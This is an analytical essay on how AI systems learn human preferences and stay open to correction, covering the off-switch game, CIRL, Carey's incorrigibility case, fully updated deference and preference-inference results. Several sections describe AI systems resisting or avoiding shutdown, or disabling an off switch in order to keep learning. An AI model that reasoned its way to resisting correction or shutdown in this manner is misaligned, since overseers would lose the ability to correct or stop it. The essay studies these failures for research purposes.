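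In an example from Carroll and colleagues' paper, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing seems to respect her values, while helping her order respects her freedom to change them. If Alice had set the system up as a diet coach, it could reasonably refuse at first and remind her why she had asked it to. A general-purpose assistant has no agreed role like this, so its designers would have to decide how many times she must ask before it helps.

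## Keeping the system uncertain and open to correction

Each view so far depends on designers getting something right in advance, such as a model of human error, a set of questions, an extrapolation or a limit on influence. On the fifth view, designers should expect to get some of this wrong. Their first model of a person is unlikely to be right, so the system should stay unsure about what the person wants and treat that person's corrections as evidence.

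People can often recognise a bad result even if they could not have specified a good one beforehand. The father with hundreds of golf-course photos can correct the system just by saying that he goes there for his son. But a system that is certain of its goal gains nothing from being stopped. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to resist being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee "if you're dead". The hope is that a system uncertain about what the person wants will accept correction because this helps it serve them, even when its designers never foresaw the mistake.

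### A game with one shared score

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models value learning as a game between a person and a robot. The reward function has a parameter, θ, that describes what the person cares about, and only the person knows its value. Both receive the person's reward, so a robot that watches someone make coffee aims to get coffee for that person, not for itself. At each step, both see the state of the world and choose an action, and the robot updates its beliefs about θ from what the person does.

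The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that concluded from this that the person preferred staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each instead, they would lose 0.02, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50.

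Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no robot were watching. Someone who values paperclips at 0.52 and someone who values them at 0.9 would then both make two paperclips, so the robot could not tell them apart, even though the first would be better off with 50 of each and the second with 90 paperclips. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this assumption limits what the robot can learn. If every action that is best under the true goal is also best under another goal, seeing one of those actions can't make the robot certain of the true goal, even if the person never errs. The paper's remedy is a single round of teaching, in which the person acts with the robot's likely interpretation in mind and the robot allows for this.

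Solving the full game takes a great deal of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the amount by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the simulated person acts to teach the robot, and the robot gets more reward by interpreting the actions as teaching. Real users may not teach so deliberately, particularly if they don't know an app is learning from them.

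### When asking first is worth it

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a simpler game to work out when a robot would let someone stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth *U* to the person, who knows *U* and allows the action only if it is not negative. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is the smaller of

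E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0)

E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0)

The first is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting rather than acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting never does worse on average than either alternative. It does better than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to a user, who would veto the bad one. The value of asking then depends on how confident the system is that the action is good:

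| Confidence | Act at once | Ask first | Gain from asking | Gain if asking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Questions interrupt people, so it is realistic to give each one a small penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, the system stops asking once it is more than 95% confident that an action is good, which is sensible if its confidence is justified. But suppose it is 99% confident about each action in a group, and only 60% of them are good. Acting at once yields 2 on average, while asking would yield 5.5 after the penalty. The system therefore loses an average of 3.5 each time it acts without asking, and it no longer receives the vetoes that would reveal the mistake.

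The clip reader's system would have this problem. After twenty evenings, it gave odds of 500 to 1 that the reader wanted clips. With the same stakes, it would value a question at only 0.02. Berk showed that belief can settle on a wrong account as data accumulate, so the system may lose its reason to ask as its error becomes entrenched.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. They also find that extra uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has many options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, because a robot that is too certain has less incentive to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is hardly useful.

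### When the answer may be wrong

The robot has a reason to wait for the person's decision only if that decision depends on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the toddler might press it even when the car should keep driving.

Adults make mistakes too. In the example above, if the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e* and the system's confidence, *p*, is at least 50%, then

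gain from asking = 10 × (1 − *p* − *e*)

Asking the user helps only if the user is wrong less often than the system expects to be. If the system is 99% confident, consulting a user who errs 2% of the time doesn't help, even if asking takes no time or effort.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with one of Russell's examples, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is reliable. But her answer might mislead him, perhaps because she is deceiving herself or he mishears her. If that happens more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. At 2%, he wouldn't mind hearing her answer, but he would book the hotel whatever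 she said.

The game was meant to spare designers having to specify a person's preferences correctly. Neth points out that designers have to get the system's starting beliefs about those preferences right if answers can mislead, which is presumably just as hard. He also questions the assumption that the system always values information. Under some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case, the system can prefer to avoid information because it might be misleading.

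This is in tension with the first view, that systems need better models of human error. Users' answers often differ from their reflective preferences, so a system that represents this accurately has less reason to defer to users. Deferring less may be right when the system knows the person well, but it is dangerous when the system has mistaken an unfamiliar preference for an error.

### A fault that uncertainty does not cover

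A system can also be uncertain about what a person wants and still ignore correction, because it isn't uncertain about whether its scoring is right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The value of the risky option depends on θ, which only the person knows. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the system score the −50 as +54. The system is then still uncertain about θ, but the risky option looks better whatever θ is, so it ignores the person's advice.

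The faulty system therefore causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which takes 2.5 off the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person expects to lose overall. A stop button doesn't help if the system can decide whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can ask for the safe option and press stop when the system ignores them, which earns 0.9 on average.

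But if a faulty system can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works, it will. Rewarding the system for shutting down makes even a sound version switch itself off. Carey also tries giving the system exactly the reward it would have earned by carrying on. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the system's reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it.

Carey recommends a stop mechanism small and simple enough for programmers to verify, and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives the system five separate, strictly ranked objectives, with deference above the task reward. Nayebi proves that this works in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. An app built this way should stop showing clips when the reader tells it to. But the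 reader has to notice the problem first, and stopping the clips doesn't correct the model that chose them.

### Learning first and deferring later

Yudkowsky's objection applies even to a system with no such bug. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers three accounts of what it should pursue. It starts acting on the first, then sees its programmers approach the off switch and concludes that the first account is wrong. If the programmers know which of the other two is right, letting them take over may be better than guessing between them itself.

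A travel assistant could reason in the same way. With made-up numbers, a trip designed for the right account is worth 10, a compromise between the two remaining accounts is worth 6, and a trip the user plans alone is worth 8. If the assistant must choose now, it should switch itself off and let the user plan. But the user's only advantage is knowledge that the assistant can acquire, so it could instead stay on, study the user until it knows which account is right, and then plan the trip worth 10.

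Once the assistant has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch and learn from those instead.

Making it impossible to learn the right account of what the user wants wouldn't keep the assistant open to correction. The user's behaviour would then reveal nothing about that account, so the assistant would have no reason to defer. Arbital adds that a system averages over any uncertainty it can't resolve, and then behaves as if it had a single fixed goal.

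A good reply to this objection is that if the assistant's list includes the true account and it learns correctly, its refusal to switch off gives the user the better trip. The user might still resent it, but the serious danger arises when the true account is missing from the list. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Similarly, an app could ask every evening which clips the reader likes best without allowing for the possibility that the reader would prefer articles.

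### A preference the person does not know

The cooperative game assumes that the person knows θ and that θ never changes. Stuart Armstrong's *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* challenges the first assumption. He imagines an AI asking someone what they really want. The person says money, and when the AI asks if they are sure, they say yes.

If the AI assumes that people know their own reward function, it stops asking what they want and maximises money. Armstrong proposes assuming instead that a person has several partial models of the world, with clear preferences in familiar situations, and that their overall preferences have to be put together from these. The AI would then keep asking questions, and might ask whether the person would want a lot of money if they couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised them.

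Armstrong thinks the original assumption is harmless in many cases but disastrous if pushed to the extreme. It would probably do little harm when someone books a hotel they have stayed in before. It is riskier with the reader who has never weighed rest against learning, because the system has to help form the preference it is asking about, and its hypothetical questions can influence the result.

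### Corrections that fit none of the accounts

A system needs some way to notice when the true account of what the user wants is not among those it is considering. The usual methods for learning from corrections pick the account that best explains them, even if every account explains them badly. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot should learn little from a correction that would be a poor way to achieve any of the goals the robot considers.

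Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed this into a more general method. Under each account, the probability of what the person does is proportional to

exp(−β × cost of the action under that account)

where β measures how closely the person's actions follow the account. At β = 0 they act at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best action. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the account. If every account can explain the person's behaviour only with β near zero, the robot lowers its trust in all of them.

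They first asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table. The robot considered 19 ways to weigh three features, including the cup's distance from the table and from a laptop. When the participants steered the cup around the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weighting. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot could not represent, it had low confidence in every weighting.

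But the robot could still be confidently wrong. When the participants started from a different position, some who meant to keep the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop. The robot inferred from those demonstrations, with high confidence, that they cared about the laptop. The golf-course photos present the same problem, since they fit a love of golf well.

In a separate study, 12 people pushed the moving arm to correct a cup that was too high or tilted. In half the tasks, the robot's model included the relevant feature, and the new method did about as well as one with a fixed β. In the other half, the new method ended up significantly closer to the intended movement because it made fewer unwanted changes to other features.

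Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This is unsurprising, because the new method had only taught the robot to ignore corrections it could not interpret. The researchers also told participants which movement to teach, so that everyone had the same goal. The study therefore tests whether a robot can detect a missing feature, but not whether people's corrections reflect their considered preferences.

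This method can detect behaviour that looks inconsistent, but it would count a regular bad habit as evidence that the system understands the reader well. Suppose the system has two accounts of the clip reader, "wants clips" and "wants articles", and the reader picks clips before ten o'clock and articles afterwards, in equal numbers. The best value of β is then zero under both accounts, which suggests that both are missing something. The original reader, who picked clips on 70% of evenings, would not raise that suspicion. With a gap of 1 between the options, "wants clips" explains those choices with β at 0.85, and β would rise to 2.2 for a reader who picked clips on 90% of evenings, even if clips are a bad habit.

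Bobu and colleagues say that more expressive models make it harder to detect that every account is wrong, because one of the many accounts will usually fit anyway. They propose using a larger and more varied set of corrections, which no single wrong account is likely to explain. They concede that a system can't tell from low confidence whether a goal is missing or its choice model is wrong. When no account fits, they suggest that the system could switch to a richer set of accounts as well as learning less from the corrections.

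### Whether corrections lead to the right model

In the most hopeful version of this view, the first model only has to be roughly right. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues this about *corrigible* systems, which accept and support correction. A system with only an approximate model of someone's preferences can still predict that the person would want the model to improve. It would therefore invite corrections, which would improve the model further. Christiano calls the starting points that lead to a good result a *basin of attraction*, like the land that drains into one lake.

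In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai questions where the process ends, because the person doing the correcting may have a distorted view of their own values. They may give too much weight to an ideology, avoid arguments against their beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. They may also make innocent mistakes about which new experiences are safe. A system could accept every correction from such a person and still preserve these errors.

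Suppose that on reflection the clip reader would want clips on 20% of evenings, but asks for 60% when correcting the app at the end of a tiring day. The app starts at 90%, and each correction moves it halfway to what the reader asks for. It goes to 75%, then 67.5%, and eventually settles at 60%. The corrections improve the model but still leave it 40 percentage points above what the reader would want on reflection.

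Dai adds that if people's values did have a broad basin around them, a system that tried to learn those values directly might also be safe, so Christiano's argument would give less reason to prefer corrigible systems. One commenter replies that corrigibility is meant to avoid locking in a wrong guess, which is a greater risk for a system that acts on its best estimate. Dai answers that a person's resistance to changing their mind can also lock in errors. He thinks some forms of value learning might be safer, because people could inspect what the system had learned about that resistance.

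Another commenter expects a broad basin if the system checks its own reasoning about values for mistakes, roughly as careful people do. This seems plausible for some errors. An assistant could notice that a user always changes their settings late at night and regrets it the next day, and suggest waiting until morning. But *The limits of corrigibility* argues that a strong form of corrigibility requires the system to work out human values anyway, except in a few simple cases. The assistant, for example, has to judge that the user's view in the morning deserves more weight than their view at night.

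*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a 2025 post by Jeremy Gillen, describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about engineers who find problems, understand them and design fixes. On this view, the system's willingness to accept a fix is only one of the things needed. The golfer's father would correct a suggestion for a golfing holiday as soon as he saw it, but someone whose app has gradually made their evenings less satisfying may never trace the cause to a setting.

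The app may also change the person who corrects it. Suppose the reader's requests move a quarter of the way towards what the app serves each time, while the app moves halfway towards the requests. If the reader begins by asking for 60% clips and the app starts at 90%, both settle at 70%. If the app starts at 30%, both settle at 50%. Either way, the reader ends up getting what they ask for and stops correcting the app, even though at the start they would have wanted 20% on reflection.

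## Can choices alone show what a person would endorse?

A reader who has stopped correcting an app leaves the same log as a satisfied reader. The five views differ on whether a system could still infer from such choices that the reader would, on reflection, prefer articles.

Supporters of better choice models think choices alone could show what a person would endorse. If a system sees enough choices across enough situations, and has a good account of how people err, it should be able to separate the errors from the preferences. Critics reply that the system can't learn that account from the choices themselves. To treat an evening of watching clips as a lapse, it needs an assumption about what the user wants or what lapses look like, and someone has to supply it.

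### Behaviour as a product of two unknowns

Mindermann and Armstrong turn the critics' argument into mathematics. They describe a person by a reward function, *R*, and a *planner*, *p*, which is whatever turns wants into behaviour, including every bias. Together these produce a policy, π, which is what the person does in each situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

The system has to infer both *p* and *R* from π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that it already has an exact π covering every situation the person could face, so further observation can't help.

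Even then, every possible reward function fits. For any *R*, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores *R* and always does what the person does. A system that picks one of these reward functions and pursues it might cause a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but a system could resolve some of them by watching a fully rational person in many environments. That doesn't work when the person's rationality is also unknown.

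The clip reader's system has so far considered three accounts, including the true one, the impulse account. A fourth could be "wants clips and chooses noisily, 70% clips", which follows the noisy-choice formula with a gap of 0.85 in favour of clips. The impulse account also predicts 70%, so even ten thousand evenings would leave the odds between the two unchanged, a problem statisticians call *non-identifiability*.

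Stranger accounts fit equally well:

| What the reader wants | How the reader chooses | Predicted evenings of clips | What the app should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Gives in to impulse on 70% of evenings | 70% | Articles |
| Clips | Noisily, leaning towards the better option | 70% | Clips |
| Articles | Noisily, leaning towards the worse option | 70% | Articles |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit | 70% | Either |

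### Why simplicity does not help

A scientist would normally set aside the contrived accounts and keep the simplest one that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward function.

A programmer can reverse any account of a person's choices by adding two minus signs. For example, a program for someone who wants clips and leans towards the better option becomes one for someone who wants to avoid clips and leans towards the worse option. The two programs predict the same choices and are about equally long, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

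Some useless accounts of what a person wants are also among the simplest that fit their behaviour. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. A program that reproduces it needs only a short addition to become the account "this person wants exactly what they do" or "this person wants nothing", so a sensible account can't be much shorter than these.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a sensible account is probably much longer, because human error is full of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state how much of each price was a mistake.

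The argument is incomplete because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account was the shortest, but only if they already knew the true account. For the clip reader, the wrong account is probably simpler. Describing the reader as a noisy clip lover takes only one number, the gap, while the impulse account requires a preference and a separate rule for when impulse overrides it.

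### Assumptions that people share

People nevertheless routinely distinguish lapses from preferences, and they often agree on which is which. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

The best reply for supporters of choice models is that a few modest assumptions may be enough. Mindermann and Armstrong themselves hope that "with some minimal assumptions about planner and reward we can infer the rest". Evans and colleagues' restaurant model already makes such an assumption by treating the pull of a nearby donut as a distortion of what the person values. For the clip reader, it might be enough to assume that temptation affects morning choices less.

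A poker example shows how much the goal we infer from a choice depends on such assumptions. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand would let Bob beat her, but he is betting as though he has it. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants money and, judging by the odds, expects to win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, expects to lose. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

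In practice, we could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls only when she will win, we would say she wants money. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that this conclusion depends on many assumptions about people. They also suggest examining how she makes the decision. If Alice were a program that calculated the odds from the cards and called when they were good, her code would be evidence that she wanted money. But an observer would have to know what each part of the code represented, which is much harder to work out for a brain.

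People don't share all of these assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by the psychologists Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Most people would probably agree that someone who smokes daily and regrets it is acting against their own wishes, but they would agree less about someone who spends most evenings watching clips.

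### How wrong the choice model can be

If some assumptions have to come from outside the choice data, we need to know how accurate they must be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed choice model before the inferred reward function becomes misleading. They used a lenient standard, under which the inferred reward function only has to give the same best course of action as the true one, and a strict standard, under which it has to rank every possible course of action in the same order.

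The noisy-choice model meets the lenient standard, whatever pattern people's errors follow, as long as they choose the best option more often than any other in every situation. If they don't, it can fail. If the clip reader wants articles but picks clips on 45% of evenings, the system correctly infers a preference for articles, but if they pick clips on 70% of evenings, it wrongly infers a preference for clips.

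The only mistake the strict standard allows is about how noisy the person's choices are. Suppose a reader likes articles best, then podcasts, then clips, but picks articles on 50% of evenings, podcasts on 20% and clips on 30%. The system gets the favourite right but ranks clips above podcasts, so it will serve clips instead of podcasts when the articles run out. A model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates no error under either standard.

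These results suggest that choices are a reasonable guide to someone's favourite as long as lapses are the exception. Choices are least reliable for habits that people give in to most of the time, and those are the habits people most often want help with.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced a pass-or-fail test with a measure of the distance between two reward functions, from 0 when they rank all courses of action identically to a maximum of 1. The results were much worse than under the pass-or-fail test. If a person's behaviour departs from the noisy-choice model by even an arbitrarily small amount, the inferred reward function can be almost as far from the true one as possible.

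A nearly indifferent reader, with a preference gap of 0.02 in favour of articles over clips, picks articles on 50.5% of evenings. If some quirk lowers that to 49.5%, the system infers a gap of 0.02 in favour of clips. This mistake does almost no harm if the reader really is close to indifferent. But near-even choices can also come from someone with a strong preference who chooses very erratically, and then serving the wrong thing matters.

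Errors about how people discount the future can be just as damaging. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a slightly wrong discount rate is not guaranteed to lead to similar recommendations, as they had presumed in 2023 that it would.

Suppose a project takes someone 95 units of effort this week and brings 100 units of enjoyment next week, and the person values next week at 95% of this week. They value the project at −95 + 0.95 × 100 = 0. A system that assumes 96% calculates a gain of 1. If the amounts were 95,000 and 100,000, the person would still be indifferent, but the system would calculate a gain of 1,000. Amounts that cancel out for the person don't affect their choices, so the system can't infer from those choices how large the amounts are. A tiny error in the discount rate can therefore outweigh everything else the person wants in its calculations. Published estimates of human discount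 rates vary widely, so a system is unlikely to have the exact figure. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about the consequences of a person's actions.

These proofs show that inference can fail badly for some reward functions, but not how often it would fail for real ones. Chan and colleagues' simulations were more encouraging, since a system often did well even when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength. Skalse and Abate say that designers might avoid some failures by ruling out certain reward functions in advance, provided they don't rule out the true one. They also recommend combining choices with other kinds of data and examining inferred reward functions carefully, much as critics of relying on choices alone would.

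### Two choices against a written prompt

The evidence in favour of choices comes from prediction. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared choices with written instructions as ways of telling an AI agent what someone wants. They analysed data from 267 adults in the United States, who first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices in view, each participant wrote a prompt describing how an AI should choose for them, then made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the prompt, then checked how often each predicted the new choices.

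| What the AI received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the participant's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the prompt. Easy choices, in which one lottery was clearly better, were less informative because most people make them the same way. A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices predicted 75%, about as well as Claude did. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

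Choices produced the more accurate agent for 46% of participants and prompts did for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. When they had to decide which agent would act for them, with money at stake, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations.

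Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words, pointing out that prompts written by Claude nearly closed the gap. But Claude wrote those prompts from the participants' choices. Some participants may have described how they would *like* to choose and then chosen differently, and the prompts would have nearly closed the gap in that case too. Difficulty with words is probably the larger factor for lotteries, which involve little temptation, but it might not be for evening clips.

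### What a correct prediction proves

The experiment treats each new choice as the right answer, so an AI that predicts a mistake gets credit for it. Some of the lottery questions were designed to test for a well-known inconsistency. One question offers a smaller prize for certain or an 80% chance of a larger one. A second divides both chances by four, offering a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger one. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should answer both questions the same way, but many choose the certain prize in the first and the chance at the larger prize in the second.

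After thinking about it, someone might decide that the two questions deserve the same answer, as some of Slovic and Tversky's participants did with a similar puzzle. An AI that had learned to predict the switch in answers would then score well for repeating a choice the person no longer endorses. Others would defend the switch, and for them the AI's prediction would match both what they choose and what they endorse.

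For the clip reader, the prompt "I want to read more articles" would predict the next evening's choices less accurately than the log does, even though it describes what the reader would endorse. Predicting choices is therefore a poor test for a model of reflective preferences, though it is still useful for finding models that are badly wrong about behaviour. It checks the planner and the reward function together, so an error in one can hide an error in the other. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that where stated preferences and choices diverge, for example because of present bias, a person's true preferences may be unclear.

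### The value or the surface feature

A language model that learns from choices also has to infer which features of the chosen options the person cared about. Suppose a user keeps picking doctors who take time to explain treatments, and who all happen to be family doctors. An assistant might infer that the user values having a say in their own care, or that they like family doctors.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether language models learn a user's values or the surface features of the user's choices. They showed nine models a series of choices by a fictional user. In every choice, the option that served one value also had one surface feature, such as formal language. The test question then separated the two, and the model had to predict which one the user would follow.

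The models followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 answers, where guessing would have given 50%. All nine scored below chance, from 23% to 40%. Forty examples helped no more than a handful, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. Explicitly telling them to follow the value raised the average only to 33%.

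In the first part of the test, both explanations fit the choices perfectly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain that when two features always appear together, observation can't separate their effects. No model could have worked out the answer from the examples, so the 30% measures what the models assume when the evidence doesn't favor either explanation. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value isn't always the reasonable basis for a prediction. A user who always picks formal language may simply want formal language, perhaps because slang is hard to follow in their second language.

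The result with explicit instructions is more worrying because those instructions removed the ambiguity about what to predict. The models did well on a different task, in which researchers told them which values the options represented, so their weakness seems to be recognising the value behind a set of choices. People predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time in a similar check, but they too had been told which value the user held, so this isn't a human score on the main test. All nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, are now old, and current ones may do better.

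Ashkinaze and colleagues relate their distinction between values and surface preferences to Frankfurt's distinction between second-order and first-order desires. The benchmark is therefore relevant to reflective endorsement, but its users are fictional and never reflected on anything. The researchers decided which feature counted as deeper. This is a normative assumption, but a sensible one, since people in a separate check mostly agreed about which preferences were shallow.

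Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions to separate features that go together. An assistant could offer the patient a choice between a heart specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't. One or two such choices might show which feature matters to the patient. The method would work less well for the clip reader. An experiment could show that autoplay causes half of the evenings spent on clips, but not whether the reader regards those evenings as lapses.

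### What would settle the matter

Choices alone can't show what a person would endorse. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that inferring preferences from choices requires some assumption about how people choose. It is still unclear whether a small set of assumptions, applied to everyone, would identify what people would endorse on reflection well enough to be useful.

To find out, researchers would need to measure people's considered judgements separately from their choices. They could record several months of choices about things people often regret, such as food, spending or late-night viewing, and then fit two user models that predict these choices equally well but differ on which ones they count as lapses. Later, the participants, who would not have seen either model, would review a sample of their own choices, with relevant information and without pressure, and say which they stood by.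 In the clip reader's case, the impulse account predicts that the reader would disown most of the evenings of clips, and the noisy clip lover model predicts that the reader would be content with them.

The case for choice models would be strong if assumptions fixed in advance using one group also predicted what new people would endorse, in other countries and for other kinds of choice. If researchers had to adjust the assumptions for each person after hearing what that person said, a system would need to ask people what they endorse as well as observe their choices.

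## Who is right when the model and the person disagree?

A system that observes what people do and also asks them what they endorse will sometimes find that the two conflict. Suppose the app predicts that the clip reader will pick clips on seven of the next ten evenings, and the person replies, "No, I'm going to read."

As a forecast, the reply is probably wrong, because the log is a better guide to the next ten evenings than the reader's hopes. But the reader may also be announcing a decision, and a record of past evenings can't show that a decision is false. A model and a person may therefore disagree about what the person tends to do, what the person stands by, or both.

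### Forecasts and decisions

The philosopher Richard Moran explains the difference in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). People usually answer questions about their own attitudes by thinking about what the attitude concerns, not by gathering evidence about themselves. Someone who wonders whether they believe it will rain thinks about the weather, and someone who wonders whether they intend to take a job abroad thinks about the job. On Moran's account, people have authority over such answers, even without an especially clear view of their own psychology, because they reach them by making up their minds, and nobody else can do that for them.

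People can also learn about themselves from evidence, much as an observer would. Someone might accept a therapist's evidence that they resent their brother, yet believe he has done nothing to deserve it. They would then know about the resentment without endorsing it.

Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop and then comes near a gaming table. If the gambler asks only whether his resolution is likely to hold, he is treating it as a fact about himself and has stopped deciding. But he is fooling himself if he ignores his record. The clip reader is in a similar position. The log can help them decide how to spend their evenings, and they might leave the phone in another room after seeing it, but they still have to make the decision themselves.

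This authority has limits because people who are tired, misinformed or eager to please may not decide as they would on reflection. Deciding to read also doesn't remove the temptation to watch the clips. A decision only partly settles what a person stands by, since it can rest on a mistake they would want someone to point out.

### A month of conversation

Many statements in a user model mix the two kinds of claim. "You value nature" could mean that someone spends weekends planting trees, or that they think nature matters. *AI and My Values* shows how hard it can be to judge such statements. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties, each sent about 160 messages to a chatbot called Day over several weeks. The researchers had told Day to act as a curious friend and didn't ask it to look for values.

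Each participant also completed a 57-question survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which covers 19 values such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A language model then read the participant's chats and answered the same questions on their behalf. On a six-point scale, it matched the participant's answer 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guesses would match 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time.

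The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, a bias the researchers think it probably acquired in training. On freedom of thought, one part of self-direction, it came within a point of participants' ratings 75% of the time. But its agreement with them was only 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can score well on a value that nearly everyone rates highly without being able to tell people apart.

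The participants also rated answers to five questions, three of which they had written themselves. A model had produced four unlabelled answers to each question, based on the participant's chats, their survey scores, random values or the opposite of their views. The average ratings, from 1 for "not like me at all" to 6 for "very much like me", were:

| Basis of the answer | Wealth and responsibility | Community or freedom | The participant's own questions |
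|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants mostly rejected the opposite views, so people clearly don't accept just any account of themselves. But answers based on random values scored near the middle of the scale, and one participant said these answers were general enough to cover any kind of value. The ratings also combine content with tone, so an answer could score well for sounding like the participant while misstating what they believed.

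Finally, each participant compared two unlabelled charts, one based on their survey answers and one that the AI had produced from their chats. Fifteen preferred the survey chart and five preferred the AI's. One of the five realised that she had misread some survey questions, and another said that she always chose answers near the middle, which she attributed to Korean habits. Their preference for the AI's chart may be due more to the weaknesses of surveys than to the model's insight. The survey is also a self-description, so neither chart can serve as the correct answer.

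### What people did not mention

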